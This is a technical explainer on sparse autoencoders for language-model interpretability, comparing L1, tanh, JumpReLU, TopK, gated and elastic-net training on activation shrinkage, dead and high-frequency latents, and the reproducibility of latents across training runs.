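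The coefficient μ is only 0.000003 because the term it multiplies acts on nearly every token for a rare latent. The coefficient λ starts at zero and rises linearly throughout training to a suggested final value of 20. The initial biases let about 10,000 latents fire on each input. Training therefore begins with a dense code and no sparsity penalty, so the latents can learn useful directions before the penalty is strong enough to trap weak activations at zero.

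Anthropic did not extensively test each of these choices separately. *Cross-Layer TopK* provides some support for the slow increase, though its evidence is from cross-layer transcoders that use JumpReLU with a different penalty. A large share of the latents died when L0 fell too fast, and finding a coefficient that lowered L0 gradually took repeated training runs.

Later work applies this type of loss to related networks. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, uses it, as does *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which studies image models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also uses it, raising λ from 0 to 10 and setting μ to ten times Anthropic's value.

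The number 4 inside the tanh sets the scale at which the penalty levels off, so it has to suit the typical size of the activations. Jakob Hansen found this number harder to choose when training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, because a change in how the penalty measured decoder length had widened the range of effective magnitudes.

### Where the new recipe could still shrink activations

Let a = f‖d‖ be the length of a latent's contribution to the reconstruction. With λ = 20, the slope rule gives a shrinkage of

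40 × (1 − tanh²(4a))

This is 0.05 at a = 1 and 0.001 at a = 1.5. Below about 0.9, the penalty curves so sharply that a lone latent has no stable active magnitude, and training pushes it towards its threshold until it switches off. A latent that stays on therefore loses at most about 0.13. This loss is negligible because Anthropic's rescaled inputs have an average length of 64 when each vector has 4,096 entries.

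However, the encoder cannot produce the best magnitude for every token, because it uses the same weights and bias for all of them. In the original JumpReLU method, the sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds, whereas Anthropic lets the penalty's gradient reach every parameter. Suppose a latent contributes 0.6 on some tokens and 10 on others, and its threshold is low enough to let both through. On the weak tokens, the penalty pushes the contribution down as hard as the squared error would push it up if it were 1.3 too small. Training can respond by raising the threshold, which leaves the strong activations unchanged. It can also lower the bias or scale down the encoder weights, which shrinks the strong activations.

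Shrinkage can no longer arise this way once the threshold corresponds to a contribution of about 1.5, because every active value then lies on the flat part of the curve. Shrinkage is therefore most likely in latents with low thresholds and many weak activations. Anthropic's note does not report the final thresholds or γ, so readers cannot tell from it how often this happens.

The term for silent latents can have the opposite effect. Suppose a latent fires on a share p of tokens, its decoder direction has length 1, and training can adjust only its bias. The push on the silent tokens then raises its active magnitudes by

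μ(1 − p) / (2p)

With Anthropic's μ, this is 0.015 for a latent that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens and 1.5 for one that fires on 1 in a million. The encoder weights can offset some of the increase, but the activations of very rare latents might still be too large.

### Constraints and additions to TopK

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) replaces the tuned sparsity penalty with a hard limit, partly because of shrinkage. Whether this helps depends on what the limit applies to. If it caps the sum of the magnitudes, they shrink just as much as under an L1 penalty with some value of λ, because the best solution satisfies the same conditions.

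*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity terms to TopK autoencoders for image models, applying them to the activations before TopK selects the largest. A term that grows with activation magnitude can bring back some of the shrinkage that TopK removes.

### Dead latents and shrinkage as one problem

In their May 2026 paper on feature starvation, Chaudhry and colleagues attribute both dead latents and shrinkage to overlapping decoder directions. When two directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can greatly change the best activation magnitudes. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, moving the input by 0.1 along the difference between them raises one magnitude by about 0.7 and lowers the other by the same amount.

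A single-layer encoder would need very large weights to follow such changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the unstable latents' pre-activations below zero, where the ReLU passes no gradient and the latents die. They connect this to shrinkage because suppressing unwanted overlapping latents takes a heavier L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations of latents that should fire.

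The argument is more convincing for dead latents than for shrinkage. An L1 penalty shrinks a latent by λ/2 even when it overlaps with nothing, so overlap can worsen the bias but does not cause it. TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 shrinkage, can still have many dead latents.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, has the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢfᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢ²

The weights wᵢ come from each latent's running average activation. The squared term makes the optimal magnitudes less sensitive to the input. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that when the input changes, the optimal magnitudes move by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the length of the input change.

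The squared term also causes shrinkage of its own. A lone latent's best magnitude is

(g − λ₁w) / (1 + 2λ₂)

Their theorem on eliminating shrinkage covers only the shrinkage caused by λ₁, because the ideal solution used for comparison already includes the squared term. At λ₂ = 0.0001, the lowest value they tried, the squared term has little effect if the loss is computed exactly as written. A lone latent shrinks by 0.02%, and the theorem's limit on how far the magnitudes can move is 35 times as far as the input moves. But their reported errors appear to be averages over the entries of the vector. If the training loss uses the same average, the squared term is 512 times as strong on Pythia-70M, which lowers the limit from 35 to about 1.6 and raises the shrinkage to about 9%.

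The weights do not remove the L1 shrinkage either. The theorem requires the penalty on useful latents to approach zero. In practice, a latent's weight is some power of the ratio of a reference level to its average activation. The reference is the mean for the most active latents, which are the top 5% in the settings used for Llama. Every latent outside that group has an average below the reference, so at least 95% of latents are penalized at the full L1 rate or more.

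The results are consistent with some remaining shrinkage. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 128, the new method had a shrinkage ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.954 for TopK. It explained 85.4% of the variance, and an unbiased reconstruction that explained this much would have a ratio of about 0.92, so incomplete reconstruction accounts for only part of the shortfall from 1.

The main benefit is fewer dead latents, at the cost of a less accurate reconstruction:

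| Model and approximate L0 | TopK: dead | TopK: variance explained | Elastic net: dead | Elastic net: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 68.0% | 6.6% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 76.0% | 1.3% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 90.4% | 3.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 65.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |

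Chaudhry and colleagues left out the mechanism that OpenAI's original TopK autoencoders used to revive dead latents, so that they could compare the methods without such aids. The table therefore probably overstates how many latents die in TopK autoencoders as researchers normally train them.

The paper also attributes the method's more even use of latents to heavier penalties on the most active latents, but its formula for the weights gives those latents the lightest penalties. The squared term may be responsible instead, because it is smaller when two similar latents share an activation than when one latent carries all of it.

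## What is lost when magnitude is no longer penalised

JumpReLU and TopK limit how many latents fire without limiting how strongly they fire. This removes the shrinkage, but penalising magnitude may also have been useful. The clearest evidence is that the set of important latents is much more consistent across autoencoders trained from different random seeds when the loss penalises magnitude. Evidence that unpenalised latents are harder to interpret is weaker.

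### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Anthropic set aside its first tanh penalty because too many latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders also produce such latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted them in their Gemma 2 9B autoencoders, using 10,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Both designs consistently had more of them than the gated design, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. The number fell close to zero in the sparsest autoencoders. When the cut-off was lowered to 1% of tokens, the gated autoencoders had about as many as JumpReLU, and considerably more at high L0.

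High-frequency latents, which fire on at least 10% of tokens, never exceeded 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 of 131,000 latents. Still, 79 such latents would account for about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable share for someone reading a list of 100.

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly had found the same pattern earlier, when they compared TopK and gated autoencoders with standard L1 ones in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, TopK in that comparison tended to have more high-frequency latents than the gated design, and these latents were less interpretable when the autoencoder was not very sparse. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as informal, like findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same tendency in JumpReLU's high-frequency latents, which became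 easier to interpret as sparsity increased.

High-frequency latents are rare in gated autoencoders even though the L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so penalising the reported magnitudes can't be the cause. The comparison therefore suggests that an L1 penalty on the gates, which determine whether latents fire, discourages high-frequency latents more than a penalty on the number of active latents does.

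Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could lower the number of high-frequency latents, but warned that it might also reduce JumpReLU's advantage in fidelity. They suggested that gated autoencoders may already be close to the best fidelity possible without such latents. If so, part of the newer designs' advantage comes from latents that researchers would rather not have. Comparing fidelity at the same L0 with and without Gemma Scope 2's penalty on frequent firing would test this.

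High-frequency latents also depend on details of training unrelated to magnitude. In August 2024, Anthropic tried the tanh penalty again and no longer saw the earlier problem. High-frequency latents were about as common and as interpretable in the tanh autoencoders as in other designs. The team's best guess was that its new training setup from April was responsible, but it had not tested the changes separately.

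### What interpretability scores can detect

The three designs were similarly interpretable in 405 human ratings of Gemma 2 9B latents. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, which had L0 values near 20, 75 and 150 for each design at each site. For each latent, the raters saw examples from its full range of activation and decided whether it had mostly a single meaning.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also automatically scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained each latent from example texts, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token in those texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. Even latents from an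 untrained, random autoencoder scored clearly above zero, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a latent is meaningful.

Neither study can settle whether high-frequency latents are a problem, because random sampling rarely selects them. If 0.06% of latents are high-frequency, a random sample of 405 has only about a one-in-five chance of including one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later raised this objection to the standard method themselves, arguing that a uniform average over latents does not penalise an autoencoder for latents that fire often and mean little. They explored weighting each score by how often the latent fires. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 100, a latent that fires on half of all tokens receives less than 0.001% of the weight in a uniform average but accounts for 0.5% of all activations.

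Anthropic's August 2024 tests compared six types of autoencoder, each with about 260,000 latents, on a medium-sized language model. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku was given the texts that most strongly activated a latent and predicted which of two nearly identical sentences had also activated it. In another, it was given the top texts for two latents and predicted which latent a new example would activate. The newer designs beat the standard L1 autoencoder and had similar scores.

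This result favours removing shrinkage, but Anthropic compared the autoencoders at equal squared error. Shrinkage adds to an L1 autoencoder's error, so it needs a lighter penalty and more active latents to match the others, and the additional latents may be less interpretable. Some of the L1 autoencoder's disadvantage could therefore come from this matching.

OpenAI's tests in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* are less exposed to this problem, because one of them compared TopK and ReLU autoencoders of the same size at similar L0. An automatic method described each latent as a set of short token patterns. The patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and their precision was only slightly lower. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Discarding weak activations may therefore make latents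 easier to explain, regardless of any effect on strong ones.

### Agreement between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that TopK autoencoders disagree even on the latents that matter most to the language model, and that a small L1 penalty on the magnitudes restores agreement.

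Massive activations are extremely large values that a language model produces in a few entries of its activation vectors, mainly at certain token positions. They can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component or PC1. In GPT-2's middle layer, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders there with 3,072 latents, 64 of them active at a time, from five random seeds. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. A latent counted as shared between two runs if the other run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. They then added β times the sum of the magnitudes to the training loss:

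| Penalty β | Shared, 50 most important | Shared, all live latents | L0 | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

The reason is geometric. Suppose an activation has length 14 along PC1 and no other component. A latent that points exactly along PC1 can reproduce it with a magnitude of 14. Two latents that point mostly in opposite directions can reproduce it too:

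25 × (0.28, 0.96) + 25 × (0.28, −0.96) = (14, 0)

In each pair, the first number is the component along PC1 and the second is the component along some perpendicular direction. The perpendicular parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so TopK training favours neither by much as long as there is a spare slot. An L1 penalty favours the solution whose magnitudes sum to 14 over the one whose magnitudes sum to 50.

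A second training run could do the same with a different perpendicular direction. The cosine between its latents and those above would be only 0.28², or about 0.08, so none would match. The example also shows why such latents rank as important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves (7, −24) or (7, 24), an error of length 25 in an activation of length 14. Most of that error is the perpendicular part, which no longer cancels. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1, and this alone caused 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss.

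In the penalised autoencoders at β = 0.3, latents partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50, and their total number had grown from 65 to 1,307. L1 therefore did not simply replace each cancelling group with one aligned latent. However, 72% of the partly aligned latents had a match in another run, up from 3%. L1 seems to help more generally by assigning different total losses to solutions with equal reconstruction error, so that separate runs converge on similar solutions.

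An experiment with gated autoencoders shows that the penalty has to act on the magnitudes themselves for different runs to learn mostly the same top latents. On GPT-2, runs of a gated autoencoder shared only 11% of their top 50 latents, even though the gates had an L1 penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.3 on the reported magnitudes raised this to 98% and slightly improved reconstruction, with about three more active latents per token. At a lighter penalty of 0.1, Delisle and Tan restricted its gradient to one part of the encoder at a time. Runs shared 89% of their top latents when the gradient reached only the magnitude path's own scales and biases, but 10% when it reached only the encoder rows that both paths use.

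Other designs without a magnitude penalty had the same problem in the models that PC1 dominates, although gated autoencoders varied widely. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs. The researchers periodically reset the thresholds of the JumpReLU autoencoders, so these differ from the original design.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
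|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

On Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, every design shared most of its top latents. The problem also disappeared in the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance. The problem also depends partly on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 latent's positive activations with other positive values from the same latent, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 latents were shared without any penalty. On Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure only to 27.5%.

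Another remedy besides L1 is to remove PC1 from the activations before training a TopK autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the rest of the activation more accurately. Researchers with an existing autoencoder can get similar agreement by leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking.

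Even with PC1 removed, the magnitude penalty still helped. On GPT-2, a penalty of 0.3 raised sharing among all live latents from 44% to 58% with almost no change in reconstruction error. This is the best evidence that the benefit of penalising magnitude is not limited to one unusual direction.

The stability did not require much shrinkage. If the penalty had shortened the part of the reconstruction outside PC1 by 5%, the unexplained share of that variance would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, other things being equal. It fell by 0.07 points instead, so the average shrinkage was probably small. On Pythia-1.4B, sharing among the top 50 reached 94% with a penalty of only 0.1. Heavier penalties cause damage. At 10, L0 had fallen from 64 to about 8, and more than half of the variance outside PC1 was unexplained. Combining a light magnitude penalty with TopK might therefore keep most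 of the benefits of both.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence across runs does not by itself validate a latent's meaning. The preference for a small sum of magnitudes rules out cancelling latents, but it also favours merging two features that always occur together. If every run merges the same two features, the runs will agree even though the merged latent is wrong.

### Dead latents, fixed budgets and new settings

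Latents die under every training method, including L1, but TopK adds another cause. A ReLU latent is dead if its pre-activation is never positive, whereas a TopK latent can have positive pre-activations and still be dead because other latents always have larger ones.

OpenAI's researchers found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They initialised each encoder row to its latent's decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss, which uses the strongest of the dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. The loss sends gradients to dead latents, which would otherwise receive none. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had few dead latents in their JumpReLU autoencoders, without an auxiliary loss.

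The auxiliary loss doesn't work everywhere. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical TopK autoencoders on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation vector. When this vector is long compared with the variation between inputs, it largely fixes the order of the pre-activations before training begins, and TopK selects the same few latents on every input. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, up to 99.2% could be dead at the start.

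The auxiliary loss helps latents that lose the competition to be among the top k, but not those whose pre-activations are always negative. Subtracting the data's mean vector before training helps both kinds. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tested, so this drawback of TopK seems avoidable for language models.

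A fixed number of latents per token is harder to justify, and choosing the wrong number can sharply reduce feature recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known features, in which the number of features present varied between inputs. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. The test is far smaller than a language model, but it shows that a high k is not a safe default. BatchTopK lets the number of latents vary between tokens, but the researcher still has to choose the average.

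An L1-trained ReLU autoencoder also avoids TopK's overfitting to the k used in training. If a researcher keeps only its strongest activations and gradually adds weaker ones, the reconstruction error keeps falling until all the positive latents are included.

Unlike an L1 autoencoder, JumpReLU needs a starting value for its thresholds and a bandwidth for estimating their gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, after rescaling the activations, their default values worked reliably for other models and layers. The gated design's main extra computation is still its second decoder run. For TopK, an approximate search for the largest values was much faster than an exact one and gave similar results.

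### Performance on practical tasks

Few experiments show whether removing the magnitude penalty helps with the tasks researchers want autoencoders for. In 2024, OpenAI researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 known properties, such as a text's sentiment or language. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents. The test fits its own scale and offset to each latent's pre-activation, so correcting shrunken magnitudes alone would not have changed the scores. The improvement must come from what the latents had learned to detect.

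According to Delisle and Tan's summary of the later benchmark SAEBench, autoencoders with a better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity were not reliably better at detecting and separating concepts.

The instability of TopK latents matters for some tasks but not others. Delisle and Tan classified texts in four datasets using the 20 most informative latents. Removing PC1 before training changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, even though it made the most important latents far more reproducible. A classifier can apparently select useful latents without relying on the unstable ones.

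The instability did more harm when they selected latents by ablation. They picked five of the 50 most important latents and copied their activations between sentences to try to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are". An edit counted as successful only if a similar edit from a control sentence, in which a different noun had changed, did not switch the choice. With the ordinary TopK ranking, no edits succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded PC1-aligned latents from the ranking, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. On Gemma 2 2B, which did not have the problem, the rate was about 64% with either ranking. The experiment did not include an L1 autoencoder, so it does not show whether a magnitude penalty would have improved the edits as much as it improved agreement between runs.
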